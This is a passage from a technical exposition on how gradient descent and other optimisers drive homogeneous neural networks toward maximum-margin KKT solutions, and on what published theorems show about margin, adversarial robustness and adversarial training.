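The numerator, log(1/S), approximates the smallest qᵢ. If two examples have qᵢ values of 10 and 12, it is 9.87. Let g be the velocity of the weights, which under gradient flow is minus the gradient of the loss. The smoothed margin rises if its numerator grows by a larger percentage than its denominator.

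1. The loss falls at the rate ‖g‖₂², so the numerator grows at the relative rate ‖g‖₂² / (S·log(1/S)).
2. The denominator grows at the relative rate L(θ·g)/‖θ‖₂².
3. By homogeneity, the slope of qᵢ along θ is L·qᵢ, so θ·g equals L times the sum of qᵢe^(−qᵢ). No qᵢ is smaller than log(1/S), and therefore θ·g ≥ L·S·log(1/S).
4. Putting this into the first step, the numerator's rate is at least L‖g‖₂²/(θ·g). Since θ·g can never exceed ‖θ‖₂‖g‖₂, this is at least the denominator's rate.

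The two rates can be equal only if g points in the same direction as θ, in which case the weights get longer without changing direction. Whenever their direction changes, the smoothed margin rises.

The KKT result follows from an upper bound on the margin, which exists because weights of length 1 can produce only limited scores on a finite training set. The direction of the weights therefore cannot keep changing at a steady rate as they grow, and at many moments g must be almost parallel to θ. Because g is a sum of the gradients of the qᵢ with positive coefficients e^(−qᵢ), the examples with the smallest output margins dominate it. In the limit, only those examples determine the direction of θ, as the KKT conditions require and as happens for a linear classifier.

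### How long it takes

The output margins grow only as the logarithm of training time, as they do for a linear classifier, so doubling them means squaring the training time. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, and after 10,000 passes at a constant step size its weight-normalised margin had reached only about 0.00018. When they let the step size grow as the loss shrank, the margin reached about 0.0012, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic. The margin also rose in a network with shift terms, which the theorem does not cover. Lyu and Li saw this growth as a reason to train for longer, and they also reported gains in robustness.

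A network whose training stops at an ordinary loss may be far from the limit in the theorem. Vardi gives the example of diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate passes through its own chain of weights. If training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰, the solution depends on the size of the starting weights. Small starting weights lead to the solution that the limit theory predicts, in which the resulting linear classifier puts most of its weight on a few coordinates. Large starting weights lead to the solution that minimises the classifier's Euclidean norm.

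### KKT points that are not optimal

The max-margin problem is convex for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, so a KKT point of the deep network's problem need not be the optimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) compares converging to a KKT point with reaching a point of zero gradient in an ordinary minimisation, which might be neither a global nor a local minimum.

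Their simplest counterexample is a two-layer diagonal network with the score w₁v₁x₁ + w₂v₂x₂ and a single training example, x = (1, 2) with label +1. Training starts from w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = 0. The gradient for w₂ has v₂ as a factor, and vice versa, so both weights stay at zero and the network uses only the first coordinate. An output margin of 1 then requires w₁ = v₁ = 1, so the squared weights add up to 2 and the weight-normalised margin is 1/2.

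Setting w₁ = v₁ = √(1 − ε) and w₂ = v₂ = √(ε/2), for small ε > 0, improves on this. The score at x is still (1 − ε) + 2·(ε/2) = 1, but the squared weights now add up to 2 − ε. The best solution uses only the second coordinate, with squared weights that add up to 1 and a margin of 1. The KKT conditions don't reflect the improvement because they use only first derivatives, and changing w₂ or v₂ alone has no effect on the score.

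A corollary by Lyu and Li helps explain what has gone wrong. Replacing the network with its tangent at the limiting weights gives a linear classifier with one feature for each weight, and the limiting weights do solve the max-margin problem for that classifier. In the diagonal example, the features for w₂ and v₂ are zero at the limit, so the linear classifier's output does not depend on those two weights.

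ReLU networks can end up in the same situation from a random start, which is more realistic than starting at exactly zero. Vardi and colleagues took two training points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1, and a network with two hidden units. Suppose the first unit starts out active on both points with a positive output weight, and the second starts out active on neither. The second unit then has zero gradient and never changes, while the first unit's weights grow without limit, so the second unit's weights shrink to zero as a share of the total.

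When the limit is scaled to an output margin of 1, the first unit has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, and the second unit's weights are all zero. The squared weights add up to 8, so the margin is 0.125. The total can be lowered by tilting the first unit slightly towards one point and using the second to bring the other point's output margin back to 1. A small tilt gives a margin of 0.132, and having each unit handle one point gives 0.258. As the two points move towards opposite directions, the margin reached can become an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible one. For (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), gradient flow from such a start reaches a margin of 0.005, although 0.25 is possible.

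If the units' initial directions are uniformly random, the starting conditions in this example hold about 0.6% of the time. They hold less often in wider networks, because a random unit is active on exactly one of the two points 84% of the time. Most of the other counterexamples assume a particular starting point, and Vardi and colleagues did not estimate how often a random start would lead to them. The table gives their main results for gradient flow that has fitted the training data.

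| Network | What the limit is guaranteed to be |
|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | Global optimum |
| Linear, two layers, no shared weights, no hidden unit with all-zero input weights | Global optimum |
| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights, no hidden unit with exactly zero input on a training example | Local optimum |
| ReLU, two layers, fully connected, no further condition | KKT point |
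| Linear or ReLU, two layers, convolutional | KKT point |
| Linear or ReLU, three or more layers, sparse connections | KKT point |

Even a global optimum can maximise different margins in different architectures. On the example x = (1, 2), the smallest weights in a fully connected linear network produce a classifier that weights the coordinates in the ratio 1 to 2, which has the largest Euclidean margin. In a two-layer diagonal network, the smallest weights produce a classifier that uses only the second coordinate. Gunasekar and colleagues had shown that minimising the squared weights of such a network amounts to minimising the ℓ₁ norm of the resulting linear classifier, so this optimum has the largest margin against per-coordinate attacks.

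### Residual connections and other activations

Many networks in use are not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks that become almost homogeneous as their weights grow. An exactly homogeneous network of order M satisfies θ·∇f = M·f, where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. In a near-homogeneous network, the difference between the two sides can grow at most like ‖θ‖₂^(M − 1). There are also limits on how fast the score and its gradient can grow.

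For example, v·max(0, wx + b) + c has a part of order 2 and a remainder, c, of order 1. If all the weights grow by a factor of 100, the first part grows by a factor of 10,000 and the remainder by only 100. If we divide the score by the appropriate power of the scale and let the scale grow, we are left with a homogeneous network, which Cai and colleagues call the homogenisation. They bound the difference between the two networks' scores by a polynomial a(‖θ‖₂) of degree at most M − 1.

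Their modified margin subtracts this allowance from the numerator of the smoothed margin:

( log(1/S) − a(‖θ‖₂) ) / ‖θ‖₂^M

For the margin to be positive, log(1/S) must exceed the allowance. This strong separability condition replaces the requirement that S be below 1. If the allowance is 10, for example, S must be below e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. When the condition holds, every output margin is larger than the possible error, so the homogenisation also classifies every training example correctly.

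Once gradient flow has met the condition, the modified margin keeps increasing, its ratio to the weight-normalised margin tends to 1, and the weights converge in direction. Under a further assumption about gradients, the limit is a KKT point of the max-margin problem for the homogenisation. This assumption implies that the homogenisation has a continuous gradient, which rules out networks with ReLU. It also rules out networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because their homogenisations are ReLU networks. For both kinds of network, the theorems still establish that the margin grows and the weights converge in direction, but not that the limit is a KKT point.

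Any near-homogeneous network whose homogenisation can fit the data satisfies strong separability for some large enough weights, but this does not guarantee that training will find such weights. Cai and colleagues proved that it does for one two-layer network with residual connections, when training starts from zero and every example in the data has a mirror image with the opposite label.

Near-homogeneity covers pooling, residual connections, most common activations, and fully connected and convolutional layers with shift terms. VGG networks qualify, as do ResNets and DenseNets without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard spread. Normalisation layers do not qualify, because multiplying the weights just before one by 10 leaves its output unchanged, so the score does not grow with a fixed power of the weights. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions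 that add up to 1, does not qualify either, because its output is bounded. The theory therefore excludes standard ResNets, which use batch normalisation, and the transformers behind language models, which use softmax attention and usually normalisation.

### A different margin for each optimiser

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Measuring length in the max norm instead gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, and measuring it in ‖·‖₁ gives coordinate descent. As with linear classifiers, each method tends to increase a different margin. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, in the limit of small steps, each such method raises a smoothed margin with that method's norm of the weights in the denominator. They also proved that the method's limits are KKT points of the corresponding max-margin problem. In the short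 proof above, only the last inequality changes, because g is now measured in the dual norm.

The function f(x) = x on the points +1 and −1 shows how much the choice matters. The last network in the table replaces each hidden unit with four copies whose weights are half as large.

| Network computing f(x) = x | Distance to boundary | Euclidean (gradient descent) | Max norm (sign descent) | ‖·‖₁ (coordinate descent) |
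|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units, all weights ±1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 2 units, input weights ±2, output weights ±½ | 1 | 1/8.5 | 1/4 | 1/25 |
| 8 units, all weights ±½ | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/64 |

Spreading the same computation over more units leaves the Euclidean version of the margin unchanged, quadruples the max-norm version and divides the ‖·‖₁ version by four. Sign descent therefore tends towards networks that use many small weights, and coordinate descent towards networks that use few weights.

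Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to imitate a smaller, sparse network, and each training method reached the highest value of its own margin. Coordinate descent gave the highest test accuracy, as expected for a sparse target, but its most accurate runs did not always have the largest margins. In other runs, they switched from gradient descent to coordinate descent once the network had fitted the training data, and this improved test accuracy only slightly. They concluded that the early stage of training, before the margin starts to grow, probably matters more for accuracy here.

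Practitioners mostly train large networks with other optimisers. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that all weights move at similar speeds. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, with an update that stretches equally in all directions. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam's limits are KKT points for the max norm, as with sign descent. For Muon, the relevant norm is the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices.

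The proofs assume that the weights converge in direction to a network with a positive margin, that the score is a smooth function of the weights, and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), or 1/√t for two layers. In tests on 2,048 MNIST digits, each optimiser except Adam scored higher than the others on the margin that the theory assigns to it. Adam came second on its margin, behind a version of sign descent with momentum. ReLU networks followed the same pattern as smooth ones, although they appeared to violate the extra condition their proof requires.

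### Adam and the learning rate

Many training runs keep the learning rate constant or lower it only slowly. Gronich and Vardi (2026) later showed in *Watch Your Step* that Adam behaves differently in such runs. They studied learning rates proportional to t^α, where α = 0 gives a constant rate.

| Schedule | Range of α for three layers | Margin that Adam tends to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| α < 1/L − 1 | below −0.67 | Max-norm margin, for smooth networks |
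| 1/L − 1 ≤ α ≤ 1/L − ½ | −0.67 to −0.17 | Max-norm margin, if the gradient settles in a direction with no zero entries |
| α > 1/L − ½ | above −0.17 | A weighted Euclidean margin that differs from run to run |

In the last row, which includes a constant learning rate for any network with more than two layers, the gradients shrink so fast that the running average of their squares consists mostly of old values. This average decays at a fixed rate, and the ratios between its entries for different weights stop changing. Adam then acts like gradient descent with a separate, fixed step size for each weight. The limit is a KKT point for a norm that gives more weight to parameters that had large gradients early in training. The decay rate of the average determines how fast the loss falls, and to leading order the learning rate has no effect on this speed. With the common decay factor of 0.999 per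 step, the loss halves about every 1,400 steps.

The initial weights therefore have a lasting influence. For deep linear networks trained with an exponential loss and such a schedule, Gronich and Vardi proved that there is no norm whose margin Adam tends to maximise in every run. In networks with one unit per layer, they could vary the limiting direction continuously by changing only the initial weights.

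Experiments on three-layer ReLU networks compared five schedules. The fastest-decaying one, with α = −0.7, produced the largest max-norm margin, while the constant rate and α = −0.1 produced small ones. Under the constant rate, the run whose early gradients defined the weighted norm had a larger margin in that norm than any of four runs from other starting points. Under the fastest-decaying schedule, the run that defined the norm did not have the largest margin in it.

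These theorems leave out a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that software adds to Adam's denominator to avoid division by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent and starts to enlarge the Euclidean margin. When Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on a pair of MNIST digits, Adam first raised the max-norm margin, then lowered it and slowly began to raise the Euclidean one, but only after the loss had fallen below 10⁻⁷. Accuracy had stopped changing long before, so a typical run would end before this switch.

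## Whether a larger weight-normalised margin makes a network more robust

Gradient descent enlarges the weight-normalised margin. For some networks and data, this also increases the distance to the decision boundary, so long training alone makes the network more robust. For others, theorists have proved that training leads to a network that a small perturbation can fool, although a far more robust network fits the same data.

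### The inequality that links the two margins

Lyu and Li connect the two margins through a Lipschitz constant. Rescale all the weights of a homogeneous network so that their combined length is 1. The predictions stay the same, and the output margin on an example x becomes q(x), its weight-normalised margin. If β is a Lipschitz constant for this output margin, the usual lower bound on the distance to the boundary becomes

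d(x) ≥ q(x)/β

If β stayed fixed during training, a rising margin would raise the distance guaranteed for the training examples. In a two-layer ReLU network with a single score, β is at most ½, so a weight-normalised margin of 0.1 guarantees a distance of at least 0.2.

Lyu and Li tested the idea on the convolutional network they had trained on MNIST with a growing step size. They saved five versions and attacked each with Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for a perturbation with a small Euclidean norm that changes the network's answer. The table gives each margin divided by the product of the layers' norms.

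| Passes over the data | Training loss | Margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000565 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000950 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

Robustness improved with longer training. On the training images, the last version was clearly more robust than the first, and for perturbations below about 0.3 the five versions ranked in the same order by robustness as by margin. On the test images, the versions were almost equally robust to perturbations below 0.2, but at larger sizes the first four again ranked in order of margin. Between pass 935 and pass 10,000, the margin grew by a factor of 2.6, but robustness improved little or not at all at some perturbation sizes.

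Lyu and Li suggest that β also changes during training, at least locally. This can cancel the benefit of a larger margin, as it does in the two-unit network that computes f(x) = x. When training balances the network's two layers, the weight-normalised margin and the slope of the rescaled network both rise from 1/8.5 to 1/4, so q/β stays at 1, the true distance. In general, the length of the weights cancels out of q/β, leaving the ordinary ratio of output margin to Lipschitz constant. The convergence theorem guarantees that q grows but puts no matching limit on β.

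The experiment follows one network on an easy dataset and depends on losses that ordinary training never reaches. The attack provides only upper bounds on the distances.

### A robust network with a small margin

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, compared the networks that training finds with one they built by hand. Their inputs have d coordinates and length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The dot product of any two inputs is at most c·d in absolute value, for some c < 1, so no two point in the same or opposite directions. Random inputs meet this condition with high probability when d is large.

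The hand-built network has one hidden unit for each training example. The unit for example xⱼ with label yⱼ contributes

yⱼ · max(0, (2xⱼ·x/d − 1 − c)/(1 − c))

At xⱼ, the value inside the maximum is 1. At every other training example it is at most −1, so the unit is off. Each example therefore switches on only its own unit.

For d = 10,000 and c = 0.5, each unit's weight vector has length 0.04. A perturbation of size 12.5 changes the value inside each maximum by at most 0.5, so the example's own unit stays on and all the others stay off. The network therefore withstands every perturbation up to size 12.5, or (1 − c)√d/4 in general. No classifier that gets both classes right could do better by more than a constant factor, because any two inputs are at most 2√d apart.

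This robustness requires large weights. Suppose the training set has 10,000 examples at right angles to one another, half in each class. Vardi and colleagues compare their robust network with a version without shift terms, in which all the other units sit exactly at their switching points. The table adds a network with one unit per class, which responds to the average direction of that class. All three networks have an output margin of 1 on every example. The weight-normalised margins in the table are calculated after balancing each unit's weights between the layers.

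| Network | Sum of squared weights | Weight-normalised margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, negative shifts | 20,004 | 0.00005 | at least 50 |
| One unit per example, no shifts | 200 | 0.005 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no shifts | 2.8 | 0.35 | 1 |

The most robust network has by far the smallest weight-normalised margin. Its negative shifts protect each example from the units that belong to other examples, but they make up about half of its squared weights. Without these shifts, an attacker can switch on thousands of units at once by adding a small amount of every example from the opposite class to the input.

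### One perturbation for every example

The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers any KKT point of the max-margin problem for a two-layer ReLU network of any width. Let p be the largest absolute dot product between two training inputs, n the number of examples and s the share of examples in the smaller class. If

n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1))

then a single vector z fools the network on the whole training set. Subtracting z from any positive example makes the score negative, and adding z to any negative example makes it positive. The vector is a multiple of y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ, the sum of the inputs signed by their labels, and its length is at most a constant times √(d/n)/s.

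The proof works directly with the KKT conditions. They require each unit's weight vector to be a combination of the training inputs that switch it on. In a unit with a positive output weight, positive examples enter with a plus sign and negative examples with a minus sign. For a unit with a negative output weight, the signs are reversed. The argument for a positive example then runs as follows:

1. Every example has an output margin of exactly 1. If one had more, the KKT conditions would remove it from all the weight vectors, and its score could come only from small overlaps with other inputs. Some other example would then need such a large coefficient that its own output margin exceeded 1, which would remove it too, a contradiction.
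2. Moving against the signed sum lowers the input to every positive unit, because each training input in the unit's weight vector overlaps strongly with its own term in the sum and only weakly with the rest.
3. The same move raises the input to every negative unit. Some of these units may be off at first, but the small overlaps limit how far below zero their inputs can be, so a short move brings them all to their switching points.
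4. A further move raises the negative units' total output by at least 2. These units must be sensitive enough for this, since otherwise the negative examples could not have an output margin of 1. The score therefore falls from 1 to −1 or lower.

The KKT conditions also exclude the hand-built network, which needs negative shifts. Under these conditions, a unit's shift is positive if the only example that switches the unit on has a label matching the sign of its output weight.

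With 3,332 orthogonal examples in 10,000 dimensions, half in each class, the formula in the proof gives a z of length about 8.7. The hand-built network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50 on the same data. Since z depends only on the training set, the same z works against every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could reach on these data, whatever its width or starting weights. Researchers had already observed in practice that a single perturbation can fool a network on many inputs, and that perturbations can transfer from one network to another.

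For random inputs, the limit on n grows only like √d/log d. With 10,000 coordinates, it allows about a dozen examples, and with so few, the bound on the length of z exceeds the distance between two inputs. The theorem is therefore informative for random data only in much higher dimensions.

In experiments, the effect held well beyond this limit. Vardi and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on random inputs with random labels, stopping when the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. They used inputs with up to 1,000 coordinates and up to d^1.5 examples, which is about 31,600 when d is 1,000. A perturbation far shorter than √d, in the direction of the signed sum, changed the network's answer on every example whose output margin was within 10% of the smallest. Those examples made up at least 92% of each training set. When n equalled d, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no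 difference.

The theory does not fully cover these experiments. An extension of the theorem allows larger datasets if only a few examples have the smallest output margin, but in the experiments nearly all examples did. The hand-built network also needs one unit per example, so it does not show that a robust network with 1,000 units existed for the largest runs.

### Good accuracy and poor robustness

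A theorem about training examples does not cover new data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the individual inputs with k clusters. Each cluster has a centre of length √d and a single label, and its examples scatter around the centre with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 per coordinate. Only the centres need to be nearly orthogonal, so the training set can be much larger than d.

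They proved two results about every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network trained on at least k(ln d)² examples. Both hold with high probability over the training set, provided d is large enough and n isn't astronomically large:

- The network classifies almost all new examples correctly, even if it has far more weights than there are training examples.
- A single vector of length at most a constant times √(d/k)/s changes its answer on almost all new examples, where s is now the share of clusters in the smaller class.

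A hand-built network with one unit per cluster is also accurate, and it withstands perturbations up to √d/8. The gap in robustness between the two networks widens as the number of clusters grows.

A linear classifier gives the intuition. Its weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each signed by its label, divided by d. The score on a typical example is about 1, because only one cluster contributes much. But the weight vector has length about √(k/d), because all k centres contribute to it, so the boundary is only about √(d/k) away. An attacker can move the example a little in the direction of every cluster, and the k changes in the score add up. Frei and colleagues show that the nonlinear networks at KKT points are sensitive to all k directions in the same way.

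This weakness is not inherent in the data. When the clusters are tight, with σ = 1/√d, a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training example is also accurate, and fooling it takes a perturbation of order √d. The bias of gradient flow towards KKT points therefore leads to both good accuracy and poor robustness.

Like those of the earlier theorem, these conditions suit very high dimensions. With 10,000 coordinates and exactly orthogonal centres, they allow up to 26 tight clusters but not even two clusters with σ = 1.

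### An activation that favours separate clusters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the hidden units and kept almost the same data. Their centres have length 1, so all distances shrink by a factor of √d. In place of ReLU they use a polynomial version, pReLU, in which a unit with input weights w and output weight v contributes

v · max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖₂^(p − 1)

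For p = 1 this unit is a ReLU. For larger p and an input x of length 1, its output is the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. With p = 3 and an angle of 60 degrees, the output is a quarter of the ReLU output. The unit therefore responds mainly to inputs that point in almost the same direction as w.

Min and Vidal analyse two classifiers for K clusters, both accurate on unperturbed data. The first has a unit for each class, pointing in the average direction of that class's clusters. Attacks slightly larger than 1/√K fool it, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters. The second has a unit for each cluster and, for p ≥ 2, withstands attacks up to almost √2/2, or about 0.71, which is half the distance between two cluster centres.

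Training from very small weights explains why the activation matters. The units first turn towards certain directions while staying small, and only then grow. During the first stage, each cluster centre that switches a unit on pulls it with a strength proportional to the cosine between them, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a unit has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two centres of its class:

- With p = 1, both centres pull equally, so the unit turns towards their average.
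- With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which is the unit's own direction, so it does not turn.
- With p = 3, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, so the unit turns towards the nearer centre.

*Feature Averaging* (2024), which also studies clusters with orthogonal centres, treats averaging as an implicit bias of gradient descent that leads to non-robust networks.

The pReLU network is still homogeneous of order 2, so its weight-normalised margin is defined as before. The activation changes which classifier has the larger margin. The table gives the margins for ten clusters with no spread, five in each class.

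| | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-normalised margin, one unit per class | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Weight-normalised margin, one unit per cluster | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Distance to the boundary, one unit per class | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Distance to the boundary, one unit per cluster | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With ReLU, the less robust classifier has the larger weight-normalised margin, but with p = 3 the more robust one does. This is because an averaged unit's weight vector is at a wide angle to each of its five clusters, and the polynomial activation reduces the unit's output so much that it needs larger weights to reach the same score.

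The robustness theorems in the 2024 paper are about the two explicit classifiers. The claim that gradient flow reaches these classifiers was a conjecture, supported by a theorem about the first stage of training on the exact cluster centres. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a 2025 follow-up in which Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow finds robust classifiers for clusters with orthonormal centres.

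Experiments agreed with the conjecture. On ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the largest units of a trained network pointed towards the two class averages when p was 1 and towards the ten individual centres when p was 3. The network with p = 3 was much more robust to adversarial attacks.

Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Robustness to per-pixel attacks rose with p, and accuracy on unperturbed images was slightly higher than with ReLU. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Robustness also rose with p on the original ten-digit task and on photographs that a pretrained network had converted into features.

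### Reaching the best distance slowly

Ordinary ReLU units can also lead to the best possible distance if the data are simple enough. Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The output weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the other four parameters. The two training examples are x = −1, with label −1, and x = 1, with label +1. The best boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both. Once the average exponential loss falls below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = ½ and w₂ = −½, which puts the boundary at 0.

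Gradient descent with a small fixed step reaches the same limit, but for almost every starting point the gap to the best distance shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues describe this as the first explicit lower bound on the convergence rate of the input-space margin in a nonlinear model. Each unit eventually responds to only one of the two examples, and the boundary is then at

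x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

From that point on, w₁ and b₁ change by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. The sum w₂ + b₂ also stays fixed. As the two units' updates become equal, the numerator approaches a constant set by the initial weights, while the denominator grows like ln t. The effect of the initial weights on the boundary therefore fades very slowly. If the numerator is 1, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of its best position takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

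The two kinds of margin can even move in opposite directions during training. The next table shows training under the update rules of Smorodinsky and colleagues, starting from w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2 and zero shifts, with a step size of 0.05. The weight-normalised margin is the smaller output margin divided by the length of the vector of the four trained parameters.

| Steps | Weight-normalised margin | Input-space margin |
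|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 600 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 20 million | 0.99 | 0.92 |

With zero shifts, the boundary starts at 0, the best position. The two units begin with different weights and grow at different speeds, which pushes the boundary away from 0 while the weight-normalised margin rises more than tenfold. Later the weight-normalised margin and the distance increase together, but regaining most of the lost distance takes millions of steps.

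Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials from a standard random initialisation with zero shifts, and gradient descent reached a low loss in 2,368 of them. According to their formula, slightly more than 10% of such runs end with a numerator of at least 1. Taking larger steps once the loss is low speeds up convergence for linear classifiers, but the researchers warn that in a nonlinear network such steps could overshoot and switch ReLU units off permanently.

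The slow rate matters most when the distance must be very close to the optimum. In the run above, the network's distance is 92% of the optimum after 20 million steps, and it never falls far below 80%.

### Where the assumptions differ

| Result | Data | Hidden units | Starting weights | Robustness in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Few, nearly orthogonal examples | ReLU with shifts, any number | Any that lead to a low loss | Poor on training examples |
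| Frei and colleagues | Clusters with nearly orthogonal centres | ReLU with shifts, any number | Any that lead to a low loss | Poor on new examples |
| Min and Vidal | Clusters with orthonormal centres | pReLU without shifts, p ≥ 3, many units | Very small | Good on new examples |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues | One example per class, one coordinate | Two ReLU units with shifts, fixed output weights | Almost any that lead to a low loss | Best possible, reached slowly |

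Frei et al. and Min and Vidal reach opposite conclusions on nearly the same data, mainly because they use different activations. Their results also differ in scope. The ReLU theorem applies to every KKT point, so no choice of starting weights or width can avoid the weakness. The pReLU argument concerns training from very small weights, where the direction in which the units turn early on determines which solution the network reaches.

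The two-example result does not contradict the negative theorems, because each class contains only one example and a unit has nothing to average. In the bound of Frei and colleagues, the network's vulnerability comes from the factor 1/√k, which is small only when the number of clusters, k, is large. With one cluster per class, even a linear classifier can put the boundary halfway between the centres.

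All four results concern networks with one hidden layer. Vardi and colleagues list deeper ReLU networks as an open problem, along with whether other optimisers are biased towards more robust solutions.

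## What has been proved about adversarial training and margin

Standard training can leave the decision boundary much closer to the data than necessary, and adversarial training is meant to push it further away. For linear classifiers, theorists have proved which margin adversarial training maximises and how long this can take. For deep networks, the known theorems are about the weight-normalised margin, and they assume that the network eventually withstands the attack used in training.

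### The worst attack on a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of size at most ε lowers the signed score y(w·x) of every example by the same amount, ε‖w‖∗. This perturbation depends on the weights and the label but not on x, so the attacker moves all examples of a class in the same way.

The robust margin is the margin that remains on the training set after this attack:

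robust margin = min over training examples of [ y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗ ] / ‖w‖₂

For Euclidean attacks, ‖w‖∗ equals ‖w‖₂, so every classifier's robust margin is its ordinary margin minus ε, and the attack doesn't change which classifier has the largest margin. Per-coordinate attacks reduce the margin by ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 if the classifier uses a single coordinate and √d if it weights all d coordinates equally, so these attacks can change which classifier has the largest margin.

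Each step of adversarial training computes the attacked inputs, then takes an ordinary gradient step with those inputs held fixed. Charles and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the maximum loss over attacks equals the gradient of the loss at the attack that attains the maximum. The robust loss is also convex in the weights w, because it is a maximum of convex functions.

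### Refitting can take exponentially long

Under some training rules, adversarial examples do not lead quickly to a large margin. Charles and colleagues studied refitting, in which the learner attacks the current classifier, adds the attacked inputs to the training set and picks any classifier that correctly classifies all the inputs collected so far. Their training set has two examples, γv with label +1 and −γv with label −1, where v is a unit vector in d dimensions, so the best possible margin is γ.

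Suppose γ is 1 and ε is 0.5. The classifier w = 0.1v + 0.995u, where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to v, has a margin of only 0.1. The attack on the positive example produces the input 0.95v − 0.4975u, which this classifier misclassifies. But a new classifier 0.1v + 0.995u′, with u′ perpendicular to both u and v, gives that input a score of 0.1 · 0.95 = 0.095. The new classifier correctly classifies everything collected so far, and its margin on the original examples is again 0.1.

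The learner can continue like this as long as it finds directions at least 79 degrees away from all the earlier ones. The number of such directions grows exponentially with d, so refitting can waste exponentially many rounds. This is a worst case, since the learner picks the least helpful classifier that fits.

### A bound for gradient steps

Small updates avoid this problem. Charles and colleagues show why with an adversarial version of the perceptron, a classic training rule that changes the weights only after a mistake. The weights start at zero, and no input is longer than 1. The rule picks a training example at random and checks whether a Euclidean attack with budget ε succeeds, which is the case if y(w·x) ≤ ε‖w‖₂. If so, it adds the attacked input, signed by its label, to the weights:

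w ← w + yx − εw/‖w‖₂

The last term is zero while w is zero. Let w\* be the vector of length 1 with the best margin γ, and let ε be smaller than γ. The number of updates T then has a simple bound:

1. Each update raises w\*·w by at least γ − ε, because w\*·(yx) is at least γ and w\*·w/‖w‖₂ is at most 1. After T updates, w\*·w is at least T(γ − ε).
2. Each update raises ‖w‖₂² by 2(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₂) plus the squared length of the added vector. The first part is never positive, because the rule updates only when the attack succeeds. The added vector is no longer than 1 + ε. After T updates, ‖w‖₂ is therefore at most √T(1 + ε).
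3. Since w\* has length 1, w\*·w cannot exceed ‖w‖₂. So T(γ − ε) ≤ √T(1 + ε), which gives

T ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

When the updates stop, no attack within the budget ε succeeds, so the margin is larger than ε. With γ = 0.5, the bound on the number of updates is 25 for ε = 0.25, 196 for ε = 0.4 and 22,201 for ε = 0.49. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates.

Charles and colleagues proved a similar result for gradient descent on the logistic loss. The robust loss after t steps is at most of order (ln t)²/t. Any example misclassified under attack has a loss of at least ln 2, so once the average robust loss over n examples is below (ln 2)/n, none is misclassified and the margin is at least ε. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with n and 1/(γ − ε). In experiments on two small datasets, the margin under adversarial training quickly reached the attack budget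 and then grew more slowly. Adversarial training also lowered the ordinary training loss faster than standard training did, although it did not minimise that loss directly.

### How slow standard training can be

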